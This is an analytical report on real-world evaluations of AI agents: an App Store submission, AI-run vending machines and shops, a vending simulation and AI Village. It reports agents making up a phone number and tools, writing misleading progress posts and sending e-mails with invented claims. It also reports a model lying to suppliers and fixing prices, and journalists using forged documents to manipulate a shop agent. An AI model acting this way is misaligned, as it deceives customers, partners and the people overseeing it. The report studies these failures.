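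Two dry runs before the actual run exposed many faults in the scaffold. The agent operated the Mac mainly through the command line and the browser. When a command hung because macOS was waiting for permission, the agent took a screenshot and simulated a mouse click on "Allow". The team stopped both dry runs before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers with test apps. Setup took people about eight hours, which does not count as intervention because it came before the run.

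### Forty-five minutes, then ten days

In the run that counted, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app, all in about 45 minutes. It then kept checking on the review until Apple approved the app ten days later, and these checks accounted for nearly all of the run's cost of about $1,000. Partway through, the agent began, unprompted, delegating the checks to subagents and keeping shorter memory files, which made the checks much cheaper. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, and the app went live.

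### Five interventions and their causes

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between unavoidable interventions, which Apple's rules or the infrastructure made necessary, and interventions that a more capable agent would not have needed. They put four of the five in the first group. Their paper and their essay describe the four slightly differently, but together they suggest this list:

| What a person did | Why | Cause, according to the team |
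| --- | --- | --- |
| Logged in to the Apple Developer account | The agent could not complete the login alone | Apple's requirements |
| Approved a two-factor login prompt | macOS blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs | Apple's requirements |
| Approved the app's release | The team understood Apple's policy to require a person's approval | Apple's requirements |
| Restarted OpenClaw | Its background program had crashed | Infrastructure |
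| Reminded the agent of its credentials | It had lost track of where they were | The agent |

The count of five alone would overstate how dependent the agent was. Apple deliberately blocks simulated clicks so that software cannot approve a login by itself, and an agent that got around the block would hardly have been a better result.

The crash is harder to classify, and the team call their choice a judgment call. The program that crashed was part of OpenClaw, the agent's scaffold, so the crash is irrelevant to whether Opus 4.6 can handle Apple's submission process. But it was a failure for anyone who wants to give OpenClaw the job and come back to a published app, because the agent needed a manual restart. The cause would matter too, since an agent with administrator rights can break the software it runs on, much as one of Carlini's agents shut down its own loop. The team don't give a cause.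 Here the choice only changes the number of avoidable interventions from one to two, but it could decide the verdict in a run with a dozen crashes.

The team blame only one intervention on the agent. It began when the agent could not find the credentials for the developer account and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing the credentials it already had and dealing with the two-factor prompt. The agent searched its memory briefly but never tried to log in. It then found a key to Apple's developer service still in the correct hidden folder and used it to resume checking on the app.

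Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the agent had the necessary ability and had only lost track of things. That seems a little generous, because keeping track of things is a large part of what a ten-day run requires. Still, the suggestion did little more than make the agent look again, so the same model might have succeeded without help in a scaffold with better memory.

### What Apple's reviewers let through

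The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and the screenshot on its App Store page has visible formatting errors. The agent also made up a phone number when Apple's review form required one, choosing a number reserved for fictional use. Apple still approved the app. The team's daily checks missed the made-up number, and the team found it only in a later review of the logs. The dry runs had stopped before submission, which may be why nobody had noticed that the agent would need a phone number.

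The false phone number did no known harm. Kapoor and colleagues are concerned that the same agent asked for help with its credentials but silently invented a phone number, and that it is hard to predict whether an agent will ask for help or make something up. In future evaluations, they plan to monitor the agent's actions as they happen, for example with a second agent that flags anomalies.

They suggest that their own instructions may have contributed, since an agent that expects to lose marks for unnecessary requests has a reason not to make them. This is plausible, because the instructions gave CAPTCHAs as an example of acceptable help but left it unclear whether the agent could ask for a phone number. But the agent asked about its credentials under the same instructions. A simpler explanation is that it couldn't continue without the credentials, whereas the form accepted any plausible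 phone number. One run can't show which explanation is right, but repeating the submission with and without the warning about unnecessary help might. The team have also released the logs, so others can study the agent's reasoning at that point.

The episode also shows a flaw in counting interventions. Asking for a real phone number would have been entirely proper, but it would have raised the total to six, so the agent got a better score by inventing one.

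### What the run did not test

Apple's reviewers can reject an app for technical or policy reasons, and the developer then has to work out what is wrong, fix it and resubmit. The reviewers never objected during the run, so it does not show whether Opus 4.6 could have handled a rejection. Kapoor and colleagues consider this a plausible point of failure.

Caddora's *Seventeen store rejections in three months* (2026) logs the rejections received by a single developer who builds apps with AI coding tools. The App Store rejected the developer's apps 13 times between August 22 and November 23, 2026. One rejection was for an iPhone app that did not work properly on an iPad. Seven concerned the name, words or pictures in the store listing, including one over the word "Mac" in the subtitle of a Mac app. The log counts only rejections, so the rejection rate is unknown. But the listing is part of the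 work that CRUX set out to test, and a different reviewer might well have rejected the badly formatted screenshot.

The app was also about as simple as an app can be, and more complex apps have to meet more rules. If users can post their own content, for example, the developer has to filter it, provide a way to report offensive material and let users block abusive accounts, according to Apple's news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. Publishing a breathing exercise app is therefore weak evidence that the agent could have published a social network or a shop.

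### The warning to Apple and the flood of new apps

Kapoor and colleagues notified Apple's product security team four weeks before they published the result in April 2026, because they were worried about spam. Eight hours of set-up and $50 in model use would be a real burden for a developer publishing one app, but a spammer would bear it only once and could then submit thousands. The remaining human steps would not slow a spammer down much either, since approving a release takes very little time.

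The number of submissions was already rising. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* cites data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that suggest a steady increase over the past few years. Growth was fast in 2026:

- In April, The Information reported an 84% jump in submissions over a year earlier, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026).
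- In June, developers were submitting more than 1,000 apps an hour, a figure from Apple's developer conference that Burkhardt (2026) repeats in *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*.
- By July, submissions had doubled within the year but downloads had not kept pace, as Mehrotra (2026) reports in *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple’s App Store*.
- In October, Apple told Mobilegamer.biz that it had processed an average of 378,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks. That is about 2,250 an hour, but it includes updates to existing apps, so it may not be comparable with the June figure.

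These figures confirm that AI has helped to fill Apple's queue, but none of them separates apps that an agent submitted from apps that a person made with AI tools and submitted themselves. They therefore don't show whether agents are publishing apps in bulk with almost no human involvement, which is the more specific danger.

Small and mid-sized game studios told Mobilegamer.biz that approval now sometimes took several weeks, and that some rejections looked automated and were based on mistakes. They had seen no such slowdown at Google's app store. Apple said reviews took 1.5 days on average. Both accounts can be true, because Apple prioritizes updates and the delays seem to affect mainly new apps. Apple also said it was using more automation, had improved its detection of abuse and had added safeguards against developers who keep resubmitting an app without fixing its problems.

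### How Apple's rules have changed

In June 2026 Apple rewrote its rule against spam. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) prints the old and new versions. The old rule already told developers to stay out of crowded categories unless they offered something unique and of high quality. The new one tells them not to submit apps that are "indistinguishable from what's already widely available". It adds wallpaper, sound effects and simple timers to the list of crowded categories, and Apple may now remove apps in such categories if nobody updates or downloads them. The list doesn't include breathing exercises, but a basic breathing app resembles a simple timer. Apple might therefore reject the CRUX app if an agent submitted it today, although it did not reject the app in the original run.

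A second change, on October 16, concerned apps that show reviewers one thing and users another. It followed a year of reports about apps that produce fake nude images of real people, which Mendes (2026) describes in *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*. A WIRED investigation had found a network of more than 400 connected apps and websites, many of them posing as language tutors or fitness coaches. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes someone who took the code apart and reported that, after each download, the app contacted a server that decided whether to show the explicit version. Apple already banned hidden features, and Tsai argues that reviewers cannot catch this kind of switch however Apple words its rules. The network sometimes published dozens of apps a week, and there is no evidence that agents submitted them, so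 large-scale abuse of the App Store does not require autonomous agents.

Apple's strongest penalty is closing a developer's account, and it says it terminated more than 193,000 accounts for fraud and abuse last year. Closing accounts could also work against agents, since the CRUX agent depended on an account that people had set up for it. The threat would deter spammers less if new accounts were easy to get.

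Apple has not tried to keep AI-built apps out. A spokesperson told Mobilegamer.biz that the same standards apply to every app "regardless of how it's built". IT Brief UK reports that Xcode 27, Apple's program for building apps, works with agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and that these agents can write and run tests and operate a simulated iPhone. According to MacRumors' *Apple Unveils Xcode and Foundation Models Framework Improvements* (2026), Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, called Xcode the "best place" to build apps with agents.

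The command-line tool that Riyam documents in *Changelog* automates signing, store descriptions and submission for review, and includes ready-made instructions for agents. An agent that used it would have to work out far less of Apple's process than the CRUX agent did, so repeating the experiment with it would be an easier test.

Repeating the evaluation could become harder because Apple plans to require "very explicit user action" before a Mac app can get Full Disk Access, a permission that exposes nearly everything on the computer. Apple gives the growing autonomy of AI agents as a reason. In the CRUX dry runs, the agent granted itself permissions by clicking "Allow". If a future agent needs Full Disk Access, a person may have to grant it, which would increase the number of unavoidable interventions even if the agent's ability hadn't changed.

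## Agents running shops with real customers and money

Profit looks like an ideal score for an open-world evaluation because it depends on weeks of connected decisions and on what customers buy, not on the experimenters' judgment. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, has used this measure since early 2025, first with Anthropic on office vending machines and later on a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The vending machines lost money at first but eventually made a profit in most weeks. The boutique and the café were still losing money in the autumn of 2026.

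### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first experiment, which lasted about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the nickname Claudius. It was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers and told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

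Claudius decided what to stock, when to reorder, what to charge and how to answer customers. It could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for it to take in at once. Its e-mail tool could not send real e-mails. Messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which posed as the wholesaler. Andon Labs staff also restocked the fridge for an hourly fee, which the agent had to pay.

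The shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it refused orders for sensitive items. Its main errors concerned prices and facts:

- It handed out discount codes to almost anyone who argued for one, and gave away some items, including a tungsten cube.
- It quoted prices for metal cubes, which had become a craze among the staff, without checking what they cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when it bought a large batch and sold them at a loss.
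- When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it merely promised to keep the request in mind.
- It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out.
- For a time it told customers to send their payments to an account that it had made up.

Claudius also had trouble learning from these mistakes. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they were nearly all of its customers. Claudius agreed with the criticism and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

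Claudius made its strangest errors on March 31 and April 1, 2025. It described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, claimed to have signed a contract at the Simpsons' home address, and promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to send many e-mails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after deciding that the episode had been an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused it.

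### Seven machines and still no profit

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. More than 500 people had used them, and the agents, running on six models, had made over $14,000 in sales. No agent had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model than Claudius had used, announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1. It agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. By its own count, it had promised goods worth about $493,000 in return for $40. It cancelled orders only after someone had questioned whether the offer was viable and the agent had asked Andon Labs for guidance.

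People also prevented some losses. Pranksters copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went out because a person had to approve every purchase.

Some agents made things up to satisfy whoever was asking. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts, and when an Andon Labs founder challenged the claim, the agent gave a name and a list of inputs for the tool. Another agent, running on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, made up a safety inspection report.

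### What made the machines profitable

In December 2025, Anthropic published results from a second phase. During this phase, it moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5, added tools and other agents, and opened a second machine in San Francisco and machines in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) discusses what each change contributed.

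| Change | Effect, according to Anthropic | Why the effect is hard to isolate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newer models | Claudius became better at finding goods, setting prices and completing sales | Tools and instructions changed too |
| A required check of costs and delivery times before any quote | One of the most useful changes, with higher prices and more realistic waits | It relied on the new research tools |
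| Customer records, a web browser, constant display of what each item had cost, payment in advance | Fewer sales at a loss | Several tools came in over the same period |
| A "CEO" agent, Seymour Cash | Little help, perhaps a hindrance | Better instructions later cured some of its faults |
| Clothius, an agent for custom merchandise | Many profitable products | Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made some of them cheaper to produce |
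| Customers lost interest in haggling | Fewer unwise discounts | This was not a change in the agent |

Anthropic never tested the changes to the shop one at a time, so its ranking of them is an informed opinion. It also kept adjusting the set-up, and its profit figures combine all the locations. Andon Labs' August report adds a little evidence. Some of the agents it covers were already using Sonnet 4, and one deployment already had a CEO, yet none was making a meaningful profit, so it is unlikely that either Sonnet 4 or a CEO was enough on its own. The report does not separate the effect of Sonnet 4.5 from that of the new tools and procedures.

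The CEO's failings are the best documented. After the CEO, an agent called Seymour Cash, arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. On some nights the two agents had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the CEO failed to correct Claudius because both ran on the same model and had the same blind spots. In one message, the CEO announced a quarterly sales target of $15,000, with $2,649.20 achieved so far, and miscalculated the remaining amount by about $64.

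The improved Claudius still needed people to get it out of trouble. Claudius and the CEO were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions delivered in January until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also declared an employee named Mihir the elected head of the business, and the project's overseers had to reverse the decision.

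Six months later, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson was more confident about the machine in Anthropic's office. "I don't actually think humans can do much better," he said (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He gave no financial accounts to support this. He also has a commercial interest, because Andon Labs has since opened Pion, the platform that runs its businesses, to outside users through a waiting list.

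### Three weeks in a newsroom

Anthropic's employees had grown tired of tricking Claudius, so in November 2025 the company lent the experiment to The Wall Street Journal. Joanna Stern's account for the newspaper, which To Vima republished, describes a cabinet with a fridge attached and no lock or sensors. Stern stocked it herself and recorded what was inside.

The newsroom began with the phase-one model, Sonnet 3.7. While only a few colleagues could talk to it, it kept strictly to its rules. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, took more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day when everything was free. Another journalist cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging for goods, and it set every price to zero. Around the same time it approved the purchase of a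 PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

After a week Anthropic switched to the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while this version refused price cuts and special requests. Long then produced a forged document saying that the business existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the staff, along with fake minutes in which a board suspended the CEO's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour Cash, which eventually accepted the change, and everything was free again.

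The newsroom's losses show that Claudius could not tell who had authority over it. They are weak evidence of whether it could find suppliers or set a sensible margin, because Anthropic had by then used Sonnet 4.5 in its own offices with much better financial results. Claudius treated a convincing file as if it were a decision by its owners, whereas a human manager with the same documents would probably have telephoned somebody. How much this matters to a business depends on its customers. Few people would write 140 messages to get a bag of crisps for free, but a criminal might do so to get a truckload of goods.

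Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the growing number of messages had made it harder for the model to keep track of its goals. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions it offers to customers. No one has tested either explanation directly. Sonnet 3.7's change in behavior after the chat filled up fits the first, but the number of people trying to trick it rose at the same time.

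A later agent did better against forgery. Before a conference in June 2026, Andon Labs gave about 25 journalists at Fortune an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for attendees. One editor used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel stationery, naming senior colleagues. Vendo rejected it, though one forged letter is a far weaker attack than three weeks of them. It also refused to buy firearms and marijuana. Its purchasing was much less reliable, for reasons that had nothing to do with manipulation. Lichtenberg recounts that it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests came in together, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference.

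### Luna's boutique

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop on an expensive street in San Francisco. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, describes the opening weeks. Luna had to turn a profit but, according to the launch post quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, could otherwise "do whatever it wanted" with the space.

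Luna found painters and contractors, designed a logo, chose the stock and wrote an employee handbook. It advertised for staff and interviewed applicants by phone, some of whom did not know they were talking to an AI. One told Luna that its camera seemed to be off. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, Petersson said the founders helped with the lease and with legal matters such as permits, where Luna sometimes struggled.

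Luna hired three people, one at $24 an hour and two at $22, without health benefits. Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay even if Luna makes a mistake. Luna talks to them on Slack. Within two weeks, it had mishandled the work schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days. It had also bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, and it kept ordering candles.

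Thirteen days after the opening, Luna wrote a cheerful post, *On Running a Real Business*, reporting growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club. By late April the shop had lost $13,000. These can both be true, since revenue can grow while costs stay far higher, but the post would mislead anyone who relied on the agent to learn how its business was doing.

In August, Luna became known for dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and needed a reminder. Luna warned the worker repeatedly and then recommended the dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey). The dismissal is therefore weak evidence that an agent can manage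 staff alone.

The staff's descriptions suggest that people do much of the managing. One employee told Pirate Wires that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity" and that he had never had an easier job. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still called it a "decent manager" because it was flexible about time off. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) covers the IEEE Spectrum interview and a visit by SFGate, a local news site.

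SFGate's reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon in September. The shop's screens showed that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens. These figures aren't proper accounts. Five months' rent would account for $37,500 of the $40,000 decline, leaving only $2,500 for wages, stock, building work and tokens. Sales in an often empty shop are unlikely to have covered those, so Andon Labs was probably paying some of the costs from elsewhere.

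The latest figure, $26,247.21, is even harder to interpret because it has no label. It appears on the shop's iPad in a photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published on December 2. If it is the remaining balance, the shop has lost about $34,000 since September, but it could equally be total sales. The screen also shows that the model is Claude Fable 5.2, so the shop has changed models at least once since it opened, which could explain any change in its results.

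### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, with a budget of about $21,000. An agent called Mona, which used Google's Gemini, ran the café. Mona arranged electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating, advertised for baristas and opened accounts with bakeries. The café later passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities.

The daily ordering went worse. On some days Mona bought too much bread, and on others it missed the order deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish required. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited working memory, which she said made Mona forget earlier orders. In its first month the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, some of it on one-off set-up costs, as Landymore (2026) reports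 in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.

Set-up costs can't explain the café's financial position in November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. With so few sales, the café needs more customers, and better ordering would not save it.

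Petersson explains the gap between these businesses and the vending machines by saying that agents do best when the operation is simple. A café involves baristas, contractors and city regulators, and the agent can't operate the coffee maker. Rent and wages matter at least as much. An office vending machine has no rent or wages to cover, and its customers walk past it every day.

### The simulated version

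Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending business, before it installed any real machines. The current version lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

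Scores have risen, though not with every release:

- In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000, against just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Futurism.
- In May Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but behaved better than other recent Claude models, according to Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026).
- In August Claude Opus 5 came first in a contest with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, with an average balance of $11,182, as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports. The three had to compete for the same customers, so this figure isn't comparable with the February scores.

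Even the August winner made less than a fifth of what Andon Labs thinks possible. Still, a model that reliably multiplies its starting money in the simulation looks far more capable than Luna or Mona. Most of the difference is probably due to the businesses, since the simulated agent doesn't have to attract people to a boutique, keep a human employee on time or deal with forged board minutes.

The agents' faults also differ: Claudius was too eager to please in Anthropic's office, while newer models have been ruthless in simulations. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. In the August contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. The models in the simulations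 are much newer than the one behind Claudius, so the change may come from training rather than the simulated setting. Luna has moved to a later Fable model, so real suppliers may now be negotiating with a model closely related to the one that lied.

Opus 4.8 earned less but behaved better, which makes the balance a questionable measure of an agent's quality. If an agent earns part of its balance by deceiving suppliers and fixing prices, a company might reasonably prefer one that earns less.

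### Why profit is a noisy measure

People affected the balance of every one of these businesses, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. Andon Labs was the wholesaler in the first phase, so the agent's costs depended partly on the experimenters. Staff vetoed purchases, reminded agents that they were supposed to make money and reversed the worst decisions. The Wall Street Journal returned the PlayStation. None of the published accounts includes the full cost of this help in the agent's expenses, and the token bills for the office machines are unpublished.

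Customers also behaved unusually. Anthropic's staff bought tungsten cubes because it was funny, and the person who offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru presumably had some motive other than wanting the drink. Some visitors to Andon Market come to meet an AI, and some donors to AI Village's charity drives may have given because agents were asking. The novelty attracts both spending and pranks that a normal shop would not get.

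The experimenters' choices can also reduce sales. Andon Market has no price tags because the founders wanted customers to talk to Luna. SFGate's reporter couldn't just pay the clerk for a can of Olipop, a soft drink. He had to pick up a telephone and explain to Luna that he didn't mean a lollipop. Some customers will leave rather than do that, and those lost sales don't measure Luna's ability to run a shop.

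Nobody has compared the agents with a human manager. A person given the same empty boutique, rent and rule against price tags might also have lost money. Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 for the simulation rather than having a person play it. One event can also outweigh weeks of competent work when a shop makes only ten sales a day, or when it makes a single bad purchase of metal cubes.

Counts of particular decisions are more informative than the balance. Examples include how often the agent sold below cost, ordered something it already had, or told a customer something false. Anthropic reported such figures for discounts, refunds and store credits, and they show that the CEO agent was giving money away in a new form during the months when profits were improving.

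## Agents watched in public for weeks or months

Most reports about Andon Labs' shops come from the company or from visiting journalists, but the public could watch the agents in Claude Plays Pokémon and AI Village live for weeks or months. AI Village also adds new models as developers release them, so viewers can compare later models' successes and failures with those of earlier ones. The goals, tools and audience keep changing too, which makes any differences harder to explain.

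### Claude in Mt. Moon

Anthropic began streaming Claude Plays Pokémon on the live video site Twitch in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played Pokémon Red, a role-playing game for children. The scaffold did little more than show the model pictures of the screen, pass its button presses to the game and let it keep notes. Claude handled menus, battled other trainers and advanced the story. Kapoor and colleagues report that it then spent nearly 80 hours stuck in Mt. Moon, a cave near the start of the game.

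The model probably struggled in the cave because it was weak at both reading images and keeping notes. The game prints the player's choices as text in a battle, but in a maze the model had to judge from a small, coarse picture where the walls were, and it needed reliable notes on which passages it had already tried. A mistake in either could send it round in circles. It was somewhat less lost than the 80 hours suggest, because it reasoned before each move and so wandered very slowly.

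Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game, in May 2025, but with much more help. An independent engineer had built a scaffold that read the game's internal data, described the surroundings in text and included helper agents for planning routes. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that game-specific tools improve results dramatically because the model no longer has to rely on its poor vision. Such tools also make it difficult to tell how much of the problem the programmer solved. Gemini's success therefore doesn't show that it could have got out of Mt. Moon with Claude's scaffold.

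### How AI Village runs

AI Digest, a charity that tracks what AI can do, started AI Village in April 2025 with four agents, which ran for two hours every weekday. Each agent has its own Linux computer with internet access, a Google account and a place in a group chat. The team posts a goal in the chat, usually a new one each week. It gives every agent much the same general-purpose scaffold, which works as a loop:

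1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing its situation, its goal, its memory file, the recent chat and its own latest actions.
2. The model chooses one action, such as a click, a command or a chat message.
3. The scaffold carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends a new prompt.
4. After 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the model to write down what it wants to remember, and the model starts a new session with only the updated memory. When the memory gets too long, the model has to shorten it.

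The memory carries over from goal to goal, so an agent can keep a lesson or a mistaken belief for more than a year. It can also lose useful information. According to Binksmith, an agent sometimes stops recording that it has a Twitter account and never posts there again.

Kapoor and colleagues list the human role as "setup-only", which understates it. In the first months, any viewer could write in the chat, and viewers helped the agents when they got stuck, sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them. The team closed the chat to viewers in the summer of 2025. By June 2026, the team would announce a goal and then send perhaps one to four messages a week to steer the agents. The agents also needed the team's approval to message anyone who had not contacted them first.

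The Village had more than 15 agents that June, in two rooms, one for the best model from each leading developer and one for the rest. It has since grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day, according to *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an account by Kozobarich, an outside observer.

### What the agents got done

The results below come mainly from Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* and AI Digest's timeline. Tekofsky's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) covers the second fundraiser, and AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026) covers the second event.

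| Goal | Models | Result | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise money for charity, April–May 2025 | Four agents; Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised most of it | $1,984 | Viewers helped in the chat and were the main donors |
| Celebrate a story with 100 people, May–June 2025 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, later, Claude Opus 4 | 23 people came to a San Francisco park | Viewers helped in the chat |
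| Sell merchandise, June–July 2025 | The same four | About $200 in sales; Opus 4 won with a profit of $126 | The team closed the chat partway through |
| Run an experiment on human subjects, September 2025 | Several, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | 39 participants out of a planned 126 | The team stopped misleading statements about payment and ethics approval |
| Write a Substack newsletter, late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 did best | 98 subscribers in a week | Village viewers were often the audience |
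| Raise money for charity, spring 2026 | Several, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $510 | Fewer people followed |
| Organise an event, June 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.6 | 15 guests | A professional organiser booked the venue and helped run the evening |

Some of these numbers make the agents' work look better than it was. The agents recruited 39 people for a study of how an AI's personality affects trust, but they never implemented the different conditions they were supposed to compare, so the study could not have answered its question.

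The amounts raised in the two fundraisers would be a very misleading benchmark of the agents' capability. The 2026 agents were far more capable than their predecessors and produced several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, but they raised about a quarter as much. Tekofsky attributes this mainly to a smaller audience. Viewers could no longer join in, and agents had become less of a novelty. The agents also directed most of their promotion at other AI agents, which now have their own social networks. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

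A safeguard may also have reduced donations to a fundraiser the agents ran for Doctors Without Borders. Kozobarich notes that the agents had rules against approaching strangers. In case people did not trust a campaign run by AI, the agents put more effort into making its donation links and receipts checkable than into finding donors.

The two events are also hard to compare. The 2025 agents spent 33 days on theirs and the 2026 agents less than a week, but the 2026 agents had help from Larissa Schiavo, an experienced organiser who offered a choice of venues, signed the rental agreement and did the shopping. More than 70 people signed up for the 2026 event and 15 came. During the evening, Opus 4.8 missed its cue by more than a minute because it was updating its memory. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, three agents confidently misidentified it, each in a different way. These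 details come from an account by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which AI Digest warns may contain errors.

### Contacts that never existed, loops and misclicks

While planning the 2025 event, o3 told the other agents about a list of 93 contacts. The list did not exist, but every agent came to believe it did, which wasted more than eight hours. Tekofsky attributes this to o3's habit of making up plausible placeholders when it could not find real data, then forgetting that they were not real. The team removed o3 from the Village after months of this behavior.

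A group can make such an error harder to correct. Kozobarich recounts that, perhaps in the same incident, agents spent a day looking for a document that did not exist and then treated the team's correction as gaslighting. They took their records of the search and of their discussions about the document as evidence that it was real.

Agents also often got stuck in loops. GPT-5 and o3 spent weeks on spreadsheets and neglected their goals. Gemini 2.5 Pro would announce hundreds of times that it was waiting for something, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

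Many of the loops began with trouble using graphical interfaces. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of the merchandise competition unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded the misclicks in its memory as system faults, which led it to expect more of them. It concluded that it was trapped and published a plea for help, and the team had to intervene. According to AI Digest, the same agent still needed two and a half days to receive a single file in December 2025.

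These failures are weak evidence about a model's ability to run a shop or a campaign. An agent that struggles with Gmail's buttons might do well with a tool that sends e-mail directly. The team ran a second Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code to check whether the Village's scaffold was limiting the models. Over four months, the team noticed no major difference. This impression, though not a measurement, makes it less likely that a better general-purpose scaffold would have made much difference for that model.

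### Three hundred e-mails

In autumn 2025 the team asked the agents to reduce global poverty. The agents built a web page that helped people check which benefits they could claim, and then made a daily puzzle game. To promote the page and the game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 e-mails to charities and others. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had made up the rest of the addresses. Most of the e-mails contained false claims, for example about partnerships with charities or the number of people using the game.

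Kozobarich traces one of these claims from its source. The charity Heifer International sent the agents a polite and probably automatic rejection. The agents treated it as "social proof" that their page was useful and saved a note in memory to mention it in future messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the page to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. This may have happened without any agent planning to deceive, since each could build on a note that already presented the claim as fact.

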